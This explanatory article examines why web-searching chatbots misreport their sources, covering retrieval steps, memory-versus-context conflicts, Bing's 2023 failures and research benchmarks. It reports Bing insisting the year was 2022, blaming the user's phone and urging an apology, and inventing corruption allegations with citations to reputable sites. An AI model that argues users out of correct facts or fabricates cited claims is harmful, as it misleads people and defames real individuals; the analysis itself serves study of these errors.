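# Why language models that retrieve web pages still misreport what the sources say

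## How a chatbot answers from web pages, and where misreporting can begin

A chatbot with web search looks up web pages before it answers a question, then writes an answer with links to some of them. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all offer this. Each uses a large language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece according to what its training and the text in its input make likely. In the step engineers call *retrieval*, the system searches for documents and adds some of their text to that input.

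Retrieval gives the model newer information than its training contained, and it gives the reader sources to check. Yet the model sometimes produces a *misreport*, an answer that says something its available or cited source does not say, or that disregards what the source does say. The problem drew wide attention in 2023 with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. OpenAI's current help page, *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, still advises users to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer.

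Suppose that in October 2026 someone asks a chatbot what an adult ticket costs at the Alder Museum, an invented example. The museum charged £8 until the end of March 2026 and has charged £12 since, and its ticket page gives both prices with their dates. The chatbot answers "£8". The error could have arisen at almost any point between the question and the reply.

### What the model brings to the question

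Before release, a developer trains the model on a very large body of text. What the model can then state from its training alone is its *parametric memory*, named after the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The *training cutoff* is the date after which nothing entered the training data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* (June 2026 version) gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Any of these models may have learned the museum's £8 ticket price in training, but if the museum announced its new £12 price in March, none of them can have learned that price the same way.

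*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's training data may include material from after its published cutoff date, and that some developers publish no date. Asking the model doesn't reliably settle the question, because it generates its answer as it does any other text. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test for locating cutoffs, therefore lists the developer's date, the model's answer and the test's estimate separately.

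A model also has no clock, and its parameters don't change after training. Its training text treats some years as past and others as still to come, largely through verb tense. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) calls the year implied by these word associations the "associative current year". Because that year comes from the training text, the model can work with today's date only if the date appears in its *context*, the text available to it when it writes: the instructions, the question, and any search results.

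The instructions usually include a *system prompt*, which the developer places before every conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company uses it to supply current information in its own apps. Those updates do not reach companies that build products on Claude through its programming interface, so these companies have to supply such information themselves. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who follows these prompts, quotes a passage from the Claude Opus 5 prompt about a suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026. According to the prompt, the events came after the cutoff and Claude "knows about them only from this notice".

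In an older case, the prompt for Claude 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was the current president and had taken office on January 20, 2025. Without that line, Willison writes, the model would deny it, partly because its training had taught it that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. But Anthropic dates the training data of the 4.6 models to August 2025, seven months after the inauguration. A model's knowledge seems to thin out as it approaches the cutoff, because the web had produced far less text about the last months than it eventually would, and years of older text conflicted with it.

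A *knowledge conflict* is a disagreement between a model's parametric memory and the context, or between two texts in the context. The museum's ticket page creates one when it enters the context of a model that learned a different price, £8, in training.

### From the question to the cited answer

The model first determines whether to search at all, so it may never receive a web page. In OpenAI's tool for developers, search is optional unless the developer makes it compulsory. Google says Gemini analyses the prompt and determines whether a search can improve the answer. Anthropic's *Web search tool* gives the most detailed account. Claude searches for news, current prices, and facts about people or organisations that might have changed, but answers directly on established facts, mathematics and science fundamentals. A ticket price clearly calls for a search. The name of the museum's director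 might not, if the training text had named the same person for twenty years. The model would then answer from memory and could give a *stale answer*, one that was once true but no longer is. This would not count as misreporting a source, because the model consulted none.

If the model searches, it writes a query, which is rarely the same as the user's question. Microsoft explains that Copilot sends the search engine Bing "a few words informed by the user's prompt", and the whole prompt only when it is very short. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user is considering acquiring a company called Fabrikam and wants a summary of its finances and business strategy. Copilot sends "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials". Neither query mentions the acquisition, which is the user's reason for asking. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein.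 ChatGPT might begin with "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and send more specific queries once it has the first results. This query replaces "latest" with a year, which may be wrong if the system has the wrong date. A query for "Alder Museum ticket price 2025" would tend to bring up pages with the old price.

The search engine returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and often a *snippet*, a short extract that the model can read without opening the page. The right page may be missing from the list. OpenAI tells site owners that they must allow its crawler to be eligible, and that even then it doesn't guarantee placement. A result's date can also be misleading, because Anthropic gives the date when the site was last updated, and a travel blog updated yesterday can still list a ticket price from 2024.

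Settings that the user never sees determine how much of the returned text the model receives. Developers who use OpenAI's tool choose a low, medium or high amount of search context, and OpenAI caps the web search context at 128,000 tokens (units of text, mostly a little shorter than a word) even for models that could take in more. In the basic version of Anthropic's tool, every search result goes into the context. In newer versions, Claude can first write and run a small program that filters the results, so only the selected text goes in. Filtering saves space and removes clutter, but it can also remove information the answer needs. For example, a filter that kept every line containing a price could drop the heading that says when the price takes effect.

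The model may then open some of the pages, or none. OpenAI lists opening a page and searching within it as actions for its reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Models without those actions have to rely on what the search returned. Anthropic has a separate tool for opening pages. Claude uses this tool when a request points to a particular document, but not for open-ended questions that mention none, according to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*.

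When a chatbot opens a web page, it may get an older version than a person would see at that address today. Anthropic's tool keeps stored copies, which may lag behind the live page, although Anthropic has since added a way for developers to bypass them. According to Google's *URL context*, when a user supplies an address, Gemini's tool looks first for a copy in Google's index and fetches the live page only if the index has none. Google warns that "some information may be stale" as a result. A copy of the museum's ticket page from February would list only the £8 price, and a model could repeat that price accurately.

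Information can also be lost when a tool extracts text from a page. Google's tool cannot read pages behind a paywall, and that June version of Anthropic's tool could not handle pages that a script assembles in the reader's browser, as many price lists are. When a page is reduced to plain text, a crossed-out price can look like an ordinary one. Anthropic also lets developers cap the length of fetched text, and the tool cuts off anything beyond the cap. The sample setting is 100,000 tokens, while Anthropic estimates that a typical research paper in PDF form is about 125,000. At that setting, a fifth of the paper would be missing, perhaps including the table or caveat that the question was about.

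The model then writes its answer in new sentences, whereas a search engine would only display existing text. Parametric memory affects every sentence, because the same parameters that store the old £8 ticket price also supply the grammar. Even with the correct page in its context, the model can still give the old price, drop a condition, or merge two pages into a claim that neither contains.

Finally, the system attaches citations. Google's citations link a span of the answer, marked by its first and last character, to a web address. Anthropic's also include up to 150 characters of the cited text, which can be too little to verify the answer. In Anthropic's own sample, the answer gives the birth date and birthplace of the mathematician Claude Shannon, but the quoted text contains only the date and breaks off in the middle of a list of his professions. The birthplace may be elsewhere on the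 page, but a reader has to open it to find out. OpenAI notes that a model often consults more sources than it cites, and offers developers the full list separately.

### Truth and support

Someone checking the chatbot's answer can ask whether it is true or whether the cited page supports it. These questions are easy to confuse, but they can have different answers.

| | The cited page supports the answer | The cited page does not support the answer |
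|---|---|---|
| **The answer is true** | "£12", with a link to the museum's current ticket page | "£12", with a link to the museum's opening hours, where no prices appear |
| **The answer is false** | "£8", with a link to a travel blog of 2024 that gives £8 | "£8", with a link to the current ticket page, which gives £12 as today's price |

The blog case is a *wrong-source answer*. The chatbot repeated its source correctly, but the source is out of date. A source about a different museum would have the same effect. Both answers in the right-hand column carry an *unsupported citation*, a link to a page that does not state the claim or contradicts it. Both are misreports, although a visitor who relied on the upper one would bring the right money. Checking only whether an answer is true would miss the problem with that one, and checking only whether the cited page supports the answer would miss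 the problem in the blog case. Both false answers are stale, so staleness alone does not show whether the chatbot misread a good page or correctly read a bad one.

Research papers often say they measure "faithfulness", but the word has several meanings. Many authors call an answer faithful if it agrees with the text supplied to the model, whether or not that text is true. Others call a citation faithful only if the model drew the claim from the cited page, and not if the page merely supports a claim that came from elsewhere. In a neighbouring field, a faithful explanation is one that reflects how the model actually reached its answer. The terms "true", "supported" and "drawn from" are plainer and distinguish these properties.

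### Three explanations and a test

There are three competing explanations for the misreports. According to the *memory explanation*, the model's parametric memory outweighs the page. For example, the model has £12 in its context but writes £8 because its training made £8 the more likely continuation. According to the *source-handling explanation*, the error starts earlier, when the model receives the wrong text or too little of it, such as an old copy, a bare snippet or a page cut short. According to the *writing explanation*, the model has the right text but misstates it while composing the answer, and would do so even if it remembered nothing about the subject.

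An experiment could tell these causes apart. A tester would put the complete, current ticket page into the context by hand and ask for the price many times, since the same model can answer differently on different runs. The tester would then do the same for a second museum that opened after the training cutoff, using a ticket page with the same layout and an expired introductory price. If the errors then stop for both museums, source handling caused them. If they continue only for the Alder Museum, the cause is memory, because only that museum has a remembered price that can compete with the page. Errors at the same rate for both would suggest that the writing is the cause.

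The results could well be mixed, and the experiment could misclassify some errors caused by the model's memory. Before retrieving any page, a model relying on memory may judge a search unnecessary or put the wrong year in the query. Supplying the page by hand would prevent those errors too, and the improvement would be wrongly counted as evidence for the source-handling explanation.

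## What Bing's chatbot got wrong in 2023

The first failures to attract wide attention happened in public use, where no tester controlled the text the model received. Microsoft announced its Bing chatbot in February 2023, opened it gradually to people on a waiting list, and later renamed it Copilot. The chatbot used a Microsoft system called Prometheus to connect GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to Bing's search engine.

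Two publications that share several authors describe Prometheus differently, and both note that Microsoft has released no thorough technical description of it. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics write in *Generative AI and elections* (2023) that it ranks web pages, parses them and extracts snippets for the model. Romano, Angius and colleagues write in *A Dataset to Assess Microsoft Copilot Answers* that it summarizes whatever it classifies as relevant. Snippets repeat the page's own words, but a summary can introduce errors that the model would have no way to tell from facts on the page. On either account, the model could have written its answer without ever having the whole page in its context.

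### The year of the Avatar sequel

In February 2023 a user asked the chatbot when *Avatar: The Way of Water*, which had come out in December, was showing in Blackpool, England. *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) quotes the exchange from screenshots that circulated on Twitter. The chatbot answered that the film was not showing yet because its release date was 16 December 2022, and added, "Today is February 12, 2023, which is before December 16, 2022." It then said it was "very confident" that the year was 2022. When the user mentioned the date on a phone, the chatbot suggested that the phone was faulty, and it ended by recommending that the user apologize. Microsoft told Fortune, the magazine that published the article, that it expected mistakes during the preview.

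The memory explanation fits the start of this exchange well. The correct date of 12 February 2023 must have reached the model through the context, probably from the system prompt. The release date could have come from training, because studios announce such dates years ahead. The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023) mentions that a user got the chatbot to give 2021 as the end of its training. A model's statement about its own training is weak evidence, but if 2021 was roughly right, every text about the film in the training data would have described it as unreleased. The article also reports that the chatbot gave the correct date when asked directly. On this reading, the model could repeat the current date, but what it had learned about the film outweighed that date when the two conflicted.

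The chatbot could also have made the same mistake by repeating a preview article from autumn 2022 that called the film forthcoming. The published accounts of the screenshots do not show which pages the search returned, or whether the chatbot searched at all.

The sentence that compares the dates looks like an error in the writing, or in whatever reasoning precedes it. It contains both dates, and putting them in order requires no knowledge of the film, so neither memory nor a bad page fully explains the mistake. The later claim about the year is also odd, because a model trained on text up to 2021 has no obvious reason to produce 2022. According to The Decoder, however, the chatbot insisted that it was February 2022, which is the correct month in the wrong year. The film had not yet been released in February 2022, so the model may have produced a date that fit its earlier statement that the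 film was still to come. Everything a chatbot writes in a conversation becomes part of the context for its next reply.

Microsoft's first remedy, a few days later, was to limit each session to five messages so that too much context would not confuse the model, The Decoder reports. A limit like that could have cut the quarrel short, but it probably would not have prevented the wrong comparison, which came near the beginning of the conversation.

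### The launch demonstration

The other famous case from that month involved a known document. In the video that launched the chatbot, the Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi asked it for the "key takeaways" from the latest quarterly results of the clothing company Gap. Dmitri Brereton, an independent AI researcher, later checked the answer line by line in *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023), a post that survives as a copy in the AI Incident Database. The table compares the chatbot's figures with those Gap Inc. (2022) published on 17 November. Gross margin is the share of sales left after subtracting the cost of the goods, operating margin is the share left after also subtracting running costs, and "adjusted" figures leave out unusual items. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

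| | Bing's answer | Gap's report |
|---|---|---|
| Net sales | $4.04 billion, up 2% | $4.04 billion, up 2% |
| Gross margin | not given | 37.4% |
| Adjusted gross margin | 37.4% | 38.7% |
| Fall in merchandise margin | 370 basis points | 370 adjusted, 480 unadjusted |
| Adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% (4.6% unadjusted) |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 ($0.77 unadjusted) |
| Sales forecast | full year: growth in the low double digits | fourth quarter: possible fall in the mid-single digits |
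| Full-year operating margin forecast | about 7% | none |
| Full-year earnings per share forecast | $1.60 to $1.75 | none |

The gross margin error is the best evidence that the chatbot introduced mistakes while writing its answer. Gap reported a gross margin of 37.4% and, in the same sentence, gave a margin of 38.7% after adjustment for charges related to Yeezy Gap, a discontinued clothing line. The chatbot gave 37.4% as the adjusted margin. Mixing up the two figures in Gap's sentence is enough to explain this error, without assuming that the chatbot used a figure remembered from training.

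The chatbot's figures for operating margin and earnings per share are harder to trace. According to Brereton, neither 5.9% nor $0.42 appears in Gap's document. The chatbot also described both as adjusted for "restructuring costs", although Gap had adjusted for the Yeezy charges and for the profit on selling a British distribution centre. Restructuring costs are common in company results, so the model may have drawn on its memory of how such documents are usually worded, without remembering any fact about Gap.

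The chatbot may have received only the first few lines of Gap Inc.'s text. Sales, gross margin and merchandise margin all appear in the first two main points of the company's list of results, and the chatbot reproduced numbers from those points. Operating margin, earnings per share, cash, inventory and the outlook come further down, and Brereton found all of them wrong in the chatbot's answer. If the text was cut off, the error began in source handling, and the model made it worse by supplying numbers it should have left out. This is only an inference from the layout, since nobody has published the text that the chatbot received.

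Some of the wrong figures may be old ones. In May 2021, Gap forecast adjusted earnings of $1.60 to $1.75 per share for that year (Gap Inc., 2021), the same range the chatbot gave as the 2022 forecast. When the demonstration compared Gap with Lululemon, a sportswear maker, the chatbot's figures for Lululemon were also closer to Lululemon's results for the second quarter of 2021, published on Business Wire, than to the current ones.

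| Lululemon | Bing's answer | Current results | Second quarter of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 58.7% | 55.9% | 58.1% |
| Operating margin | 20.7% | 19% | 20.6% (adjusted) |
| Earnings per share | $1.65 | $2.00 | $1.65 (adjusted) |

Both older documents date from the year in which the chatbot's training supposedly ended, so the model could have reproduced their figures from its training data. Bing could also have retrieved them as web pages. Or the matches could be coincidence, since a single company's margins stay within a narrow range and close matches are easy to find. Gap's other forecasts from May 2021 (an operating margin of about 6% and sales growth in the low to mid twenties) do not match the chatbot's answer. The two exact matches make an outdated source plausible but do not prove it.

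The chatbot correctly gave Gap's sales of $4.04 billion, first reported in November 2022, and Lululemon's current cash and inventory. A model whose training ended in 2021 could not have produced these figures from memory, so the search must have supplied at least some current text.

People who checked the demonstration also made mistakes. Brereton wrote that the merchandise margin fell 480 basis points after adjustment, but that is Gap's unadjusted figure, and the chatbot's 370 was correct. Gordon (2023), in *Google wasn’t the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, described the chatbot's full-year sales forecast as a forecast for the coming quarter. Neither mistake makes the chatbot's answer correct, but they show how easily a reader can swap two neighbouring figures, and that a published list of a chatbot's errors also needs checking against the source.

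In the same demonstration, the chatbot was asked for the pros and cons of the best-selling pet vacuums. It described a handheld Bissell model as noisy, with limited suction and a short cord of 16 feet. The article it cited, from the American home and garden channel HGTV, mentioned neither noise nor poor suction, and the vacuum in the article had no cord. Brereton called the description completely made up, but later added that a corded version exists under the same name and may well be noisy. Website Planet's *AI-Powered Bing Makes Errors in Demo Just Like Rival Bard* also records this update.

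So the chatbot may have described a real product accurately and then cited a page about a different one. The citation would still be unsupported, but a claim that looked like pure invention could have come from another search result or from product reviews in the training data. A reader who opens the cited page can check whether it supports the claim, but can't tell from that page alone that the chatbot made the claim up. Brereton was more cautious about another answer in the demonstration, in which the chatbot said that a bar in Mexico City had no ratings or reviews yet. The bar had 500 reviews on Google, but he acknowledged that Bing's sources might not include them.

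### Questions about three elections

AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation based in Berlin and Zurich, and AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, ran a much larger test between 21 August and 2 October 2023. They asked the chatbot questions a voter might have about the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse on 8 October and the Swiss federal election on 22 October. Political scientists and journalists helped to write the questions, which covered how to vote, who was standing, what the polls showed and what the parties wanted. Automated browsers asked them from Swiss and German internet addresses, with the chatbot's default settings and no search history.

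AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics count 5,759 answers in the collection, while Romano and colleagues, who published it as a dataset, count 5,561. Thirteen people coded 1,374 of these answers. One person judged each answer, and a second looked at it only if the first could not decide. They found factual errors in 420 answers (31%), judged 416 accurate (30%) and classed 538 as evasive (39%). The report's text gives 30% for errors and 31% for accurate answers, but the counts in its charts show the reverse. The evasive group includes refusals, changes of subject, and answers with a warning that the information might be incomplete. Half of the non-evasive answers contained a factual error.

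The chatbot had particular trouble with polls. When the researchers asked in Bavaria about the latest polls, 3 of 12 answers were correct. On 12 September the chatbot put the Freie Wähler, the party of Bavaria's deputy prime minister Hubert Aiwanger, at 4%. Forecasts that day gave the party between 12% and 17%, according to AlgorithmWatch's *ChatGPT and Co*, which published the interim results in October. This compares the answer with forecasts in general, not with a page the chatbot cited. The final report also describes misreports in the strict sense. Even when the chatbot took its numbers from a single poll page, they often differed from the numbers on that page, and sometimes the parties came out in a different order. The model may have misstated what it read, but polls usually appear as tables, and a table that lost its columns before reaching the model's context could produce the same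 errors.

The chatbot's answers about candidates are better evidence that it relied on memory from its training. When asked who led each party's list in Hesse, it was right in 3 of 13 answers. (The interim report had said it was never right.) It repeatedly named Volker Bouffier for the Christian Democrats, although he had retired from politics more than a year before. He was a former prime minister of the state, so he probably appeared often in the training text. In one answer, which AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics logged on 11 September, the chatbot wrongly called Bouffier the prime minister of Hesse, then correctly described his Social Democratic rival, Nancy Faeser, as federal interior minister. A single outdated page about the campaign would be unlikely to contain both descriptions. The model may have taken one from a page and the other from memory, though it could also have merged two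 pages of different ages.

Other logged answers suggest a different cause. When asked for the most important candidates of the Swiss People's Party, the chatbot cited the party's page of candidates but listed only people from Aargau, the first canton in alphabetical order. The simplest explanation is that the model received only the top of a long list.

On 24 August 2023 the researchers asked who would join the Federal Council, the Swiss government, that year. The chatbot replied that the next election would take place on 7 December 2022, named the two winners, and linked to the government's page about that election. As in the Avatar mistake, it treated a past date as the future. Here, though, the link suggests that the answer came from an old page, and a model with training data only up to 2021 could not have known the winners. Confusion about the year therefore does not prove that the model's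 memory outweighed the context.

The chatbot also produced stories that no page could have supplied. The researchers asked it to explain corruption allegations against particular politicians, including some who faced none. It described secret payments and official investigations, sometimes with links to reputable news sites. The story changed every time the researchers repeated a question. A memorized falsehood would tend to recur, so this variation suggests that the model made up the stories as it wrote, based on the question's premise.

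Results also varied by language. The last column of the table leaves out the evasive answers.

| Language | Answers coded | Accurate | Evasive | With errors | With errors, evasive answers excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 792 | 28% | 35% | 37% | 57% |
| French | 323 | 19% | 58% | 24% | 56% |
| English | 259 | 52% | 28% | 20% | 28% |

The chatbot's error rate was lower in French than in German when evasive answers were counted, but without them the two rates were the same, at twice the English rate. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics take this as a sign that the chatbot worked mainly in English. The model may have learned more from English text or written English better, but questions in other languages also bring up different pages. The comparison is also uneven. Romano and colleagues explain that the researchers preferred German and French versions when choosing which of the frequently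 repeated questions to code, so the English answers come from a different mix of questions.

### Was the right information available?

The report concludes that the fault must lie in how the chatbot operates. It argues that early errors might have been excusable because some facts about the elections were not yet on the web, but that the answers should then have improved as the vote approached. They did not, and the report reasons that "the availability of accurate information can't therefore be the cause".

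The evidence that the chatbot did not improve is weaker than it sounds. It comes from a chart of the questions asked daily, which covers only 21 August to 11 September and so ends almost four weeks before the German elections and almost six before the Swiss one. The answers to one question, about which candidates were running in Hesse, are better evidence. On 21 August the chatbot named Bouffier and another outdated candidate. On 24 August it named the right people, but a week later it was wrong again. The correct names were evidently on the web by 24 August, and Bing could find them.

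That rules out the explanation that the web lacked the information. The source-handling explanation is still possible, because a page can exist without appearing in the search results, or appear there without the relevant lines reaching the model. The chatbot wrote a new search query for each conversation. If the query of 24 August found a good page and the others did not, the answers would have changed in this way. They would also have changed in this way if the same good page had been in the context every time and the model had used it only sometimes. The logged answers are weak evidence that the search made the difference, because on 24 August every name linked to the same source, while the wrong answer three days earlier drew on three sources.

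A citation doesn't reliably show where a claim came from either, because the chatbot could cite a page from which Prometheus had extracted only a sentence or two, or take a claim from a page that it did not cite. The report states that SRF, the Swiss public broadcaster, appeared as a source in 39% of incorrect answers even though its information was correct. According to the report's appendix, however, 39% is the share of SRF citations (74 of 190) that appeared in answers containing an error. Those 74 citations can cover at most 18% of the 420 incorrect answers, and the error need not have been in the claim that cited SRF. Since 31% of all coded answers contained an error, any site that the chatbot cited often would appear in many incorrect answers.

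The public dataset contains the questions, the answers and the cited links, along with the search queries for part of the collection, which allows a partial test that the report did not run. Someone could take a question that the chatbot answered sometimes correctly and sometimes wrongly, and compare the queries and links. If wrong answers tended to follow different queries, the search would be the more likely cause. If the same query and links led to both kinds of answer, the model would be the more likely cause. This would not prove the cause, because Romano and colleagues did not store the text of the cited pages, and no one outside Microsoft saw which parts of a page entered the model's context. Later audits of chatbots' news answers have the same limit, and experiments in which the researcher chooses what the model reads were designed to remove it.

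Before the interim results came out, AlgorithmWatch sent Microsoft six of the problematic questions. Microsoft replied, in the translation AlgorithmWatch published, that the system was "now creating responses based on search results" and taking content from the top ones. The word "now" suggests that Microsoft had changed how the system handled sources and that some earlier answers had relied less on the search, though a company statement is weak evidence of how a system works. Microsoft also said that it had corrected some of the answers, and it recommended a stricter setting for precise answers, which was not the default.

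In November the researchers asked the six questions again, at least twice each, along with 14 that Microsoft had not seen. The chatbot now gave the right numbers in two answers about the Bavarian polls and correctly described an Aiwanger scandal that it had earlier garbled. It may have started to rely more on its search results, but the improvements could equally have come from fixes to individual answers, as AlgorithmWatch believed. All three elections were also over by then, and more information about them was online. One fix clearly blocked the chatbot from answering. When asked in German which channels on the messaging app Telegram had the best election news, it had earlier recommended extremist ones, but now it gave the same refusal in English three times.

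The chatbot's lists of Swiss candidates were still full of errors, and the pages linked beneath them contradicted the lists. It again answered two of three questions about corruption with nonsense. In one answer, it accused a politician of a conflict of interest over an airline whose board he had never sat on. It cited AlgorithmWatch for the allegation, but AlgorithmWatch's press release was about the chatbot's own false answers.

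## The view that remembered training data outweighs the page

Bing's mistakes could not show whether the model had relied on remembered training data instead of the page, so researchers test this by supplying the page themselves. They first ask a model a question without a page to find out what it remembers, then ask again with a page that gives a different answer. If the model repeats its first answer, its parametric memory has outweighed the page.

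Remembered training data can outweigh the page because a language model produces each word through a single calculation that draws on both. It has no separate procedure for looking up an answer in the page.

### How two answers compete for the next word

A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks the next token from the more likely ones. The scores build up over a stack of layers, each adding to a running total. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, so they can copy a name from a page. Other components, called MLP blocks, process each position on its own, and earlier research traced much of a model's factual recall to them.

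Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, tracked a remembered answer and one supplied in the prompt through these layers. A typical prompt read "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which the model could complete with "Apple" from memory or "Google" by copying. All 10,000 prompts used facts that the model completed correctly when nothing contradicted them. The main test used GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 117 million parameters, and a second used Pythia, with 6.9 billion.

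In the early layers, the score for "Apple" is highest at the word "iPhone", where the model adds what it has learned about the subject, and the score for "Google" is highest at "Google" itself. Attention heads then carry both answers to the last position, where the model selects the next word. After the fifth of GPT-2's twelve layers, the copied answer, "Google", starts to score higher than "Apple".

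Two of GPT-2's attention heads contributed most to the remembered answer, "Apple". They attended to "Google" and lowered its score, rather than raising the score of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the weight these heads gave to "Google" by five, the remembered answer won in 50% of cases instead of 4%. With both heads switched off, it won in under 1%.

So a model can give a remembered answer instead of the one on the page, and GPT-2 does this mainly by suppressing the word on the page. But both models usually copied the answer on the page, GPT-2 96% of the time and Pythia about 70%. The word "Redefine" may have raised these rates, since it is almost an instruction to copy. Remembered answers were more common in larger models and when the two answers were close in meaning. For the most similar pairs, Pythia gave the remembered answer almost 45% of the time. Real updates tend to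 involve similar answers, such as one politician replacing another or £12 replacing £8.

Some of these details do not carry over to newer models. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results with GPT-2 and Pythia, but found that heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 Meta model. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues, whose ParaConflict benchmark appeared in 2025, found that heads favouring the context could switch to favouring memory, or the reverse, when the degree of conflict changed slightly. The competition may well occur in all such models, but there seems to be no fixed set of "memory heads" that an engineer could turn down.

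### Passages with swapped names

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) established this line of research with an experiment in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took questions with a known answer and a passage containing it, and used software to replace the answer throughout the passage with another name. For the question of whom the US fought in the First World War, the software replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", so that in the passage the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917.

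Their main model was T5, from Google, which they trained to answer questions with the help of a retrieved passage. They counted only questions that it had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated a *memorization ratio*:

memorization ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substituted answers)

Suppose a model gives the original answer 20 times in 100, the substituted answer 50 times and something else 30 times. The ratio is 20 ÷ 70, or 29%. It excludes the 30 other answers, so a low ratio doesn't mean the model read the passage well.

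T5 trained on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time, and it reverted to the original in up to 20% of cases. A version trained on questions about news articles reverted in up to 75% of cases. The problem got worse as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, with the ratio rising from under 15% to at least 50% on questions whose answers had appeared in its training.

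The best evidence that memory caused these errors is that the ratio was much lower when the answer had not appeared in the training set. It was 29.5% for questions from the training set, 27.1% for new questions whose answers had appeared there, and 1.5% for questions whose answers had not. This comparison resembles the test with two museums, one of which opened after the training cutoff.

The same experiments also suggest that a model's reliance on memory depends on the passages it is trained with. When Longpre and colleagues trained T5 with less relevant passages, which often lacked the answer, it relied on memory more. When they added passages with swapped names to the training set, the ratio for training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%, so T5 could learn a fact and still follow a passage that contradicted it.

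### Coherent passages and mixed evidence

Swapping a name in a passage can leave text that makes little sense. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.", which the rest of the sentence supports.

They therefore tested whether models would accept a passage that contradicted their memory but read naturally. Each model first answered a question from memory and wrote a paragraph supporting its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a coherent paragraph for a different answer. The researchers discarded cases where a paragraph did not clearly support its answer, or where the model changed its answer after reading its own paragraph. In the final test, the model chose between the remembered answer, the alternative answer and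 "uncertain".

The table gives the memorization ratio for questions about people, places and works from Wikidata, a public database. For comparison, the last row gives the calculated score for a model that has no memory and follows the passages in proportion to their number.

| | Two passages, both against memory | Two passages, one on each side | Three passages, two against memory |
|---|---|---|---|
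| ChatGPT | 4% | 43% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 65% | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3% | 58% | 35% |
| No memory, proportional | 0% | 50% | 33% |

All three models gave up their remembered answer almost every time when nothing in the context supported it. Xie and colleagues describe the much higher ratios for mixed evidence as confirmation bias. But part of that increase would occur without any memory, because one of the passages now supports the remembered answer. Only the difference from the last row suggests a preference for memory, and by that measure GPT-4 had a clear preference and ChatGPT had none. GPT-4's ratio reached 80% for the most popular subjects, which probably appeared most often in its training text.

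The order of the passages could matter more than memory. Llama 2 7B had a ratio of 33% when the passage that agreed with its memory came first, but 83% when it came second. GPT-4's ratio hardly changed.

These results support the memory explanation because web searches often return mixed evidence. A search for the Alder Museum's ticket price might return both the current page and the travel blog from 2024. If the model already remembers £8, the blog could lead it to give the old price even though the right page is in the context. The error would then come from both an outdated source and an outdated memory.

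### Confidence and implausible pages

A model that ignores every page would get a perfect score on a test that uses only false pages, so Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested models with both correct and false pages in *ClashEval*. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places, and asked each one with and without a page. To make the false versions, they multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, shifted years by up to a century, and changed names in ways ranging from slight to comical.

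| | Correct page, wrong memory: follows page | Keeps memory | Gives a third answer | False page, correct memory: follows page | Keeps memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90% | 4% | 6% | 31% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88% | 5% | 7% | 40% | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86% | 7% | 7% | 49% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 4% | 6% | 61% | 33% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 6% | 10% | 63% | 24% |
| Llama 3 | 79% | 4% | 17% | 53% | 21% |

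When the page was correct, the models rarely kept a wrong answer from memory. Such cases made up about a fifth of Llama 3's errors with a correct page and about half of Gemini's. In the other errors, the answer matched neither the page nor what the model had said without it, so repeating a remembered answer does not explain them.

The models were less likely to follow the page when they were more confident in their own answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model gave to its answer when it answered without the page. For every additional 10 percentage points of confidence, the share of answers that followed the page fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject and the model.

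Implausible pages also had less influence. Without a page, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg. It adopted the correct figure of 30 mg from the reference page and a false figure of 45 mg from an altered one, but it went back to 20 mg when the page gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. By this pattern, a model should have little trouble accepting a rise in the museum's ticket price from £8 to £12, since £12 is only one and a half times the remembered price.

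Other changes are surprising and contradict a fact the model remembers confidently. For example, a model may have learned a long-serving president's name from years of text, and a report of the president's sudden removal may look unlikely. The benchmark contains few questions of this kind. Its news questions mostly asked for details the models had never learned. GPT-4o got 9% of them right without a page and gave its answers an average probability of 47%, compared with 88% for questions about places. The low rates in the table may therefore understate how often models answer from memory instead of the page when a well-known fact changes.

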